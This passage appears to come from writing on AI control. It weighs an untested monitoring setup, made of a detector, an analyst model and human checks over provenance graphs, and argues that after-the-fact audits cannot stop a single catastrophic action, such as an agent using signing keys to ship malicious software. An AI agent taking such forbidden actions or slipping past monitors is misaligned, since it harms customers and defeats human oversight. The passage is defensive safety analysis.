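
Nobody has published a test of this whole arrangement on provenance graphs, so its miss rate is unknown. A useful first test would compare it with the simple detector and human checks alone, and measure how many additional forbidden actions the analyst model finds and how much staff time its false alarms take.

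Even a good result would not justify relying on the audit when a single missed action could cause severe damage. If an agent could use a company's signing keys to send malicious software to millions of customers, an audit might reveal the problem only after the software had gone out. The company should keep the keys away from the agent, or require a person to approve each use.
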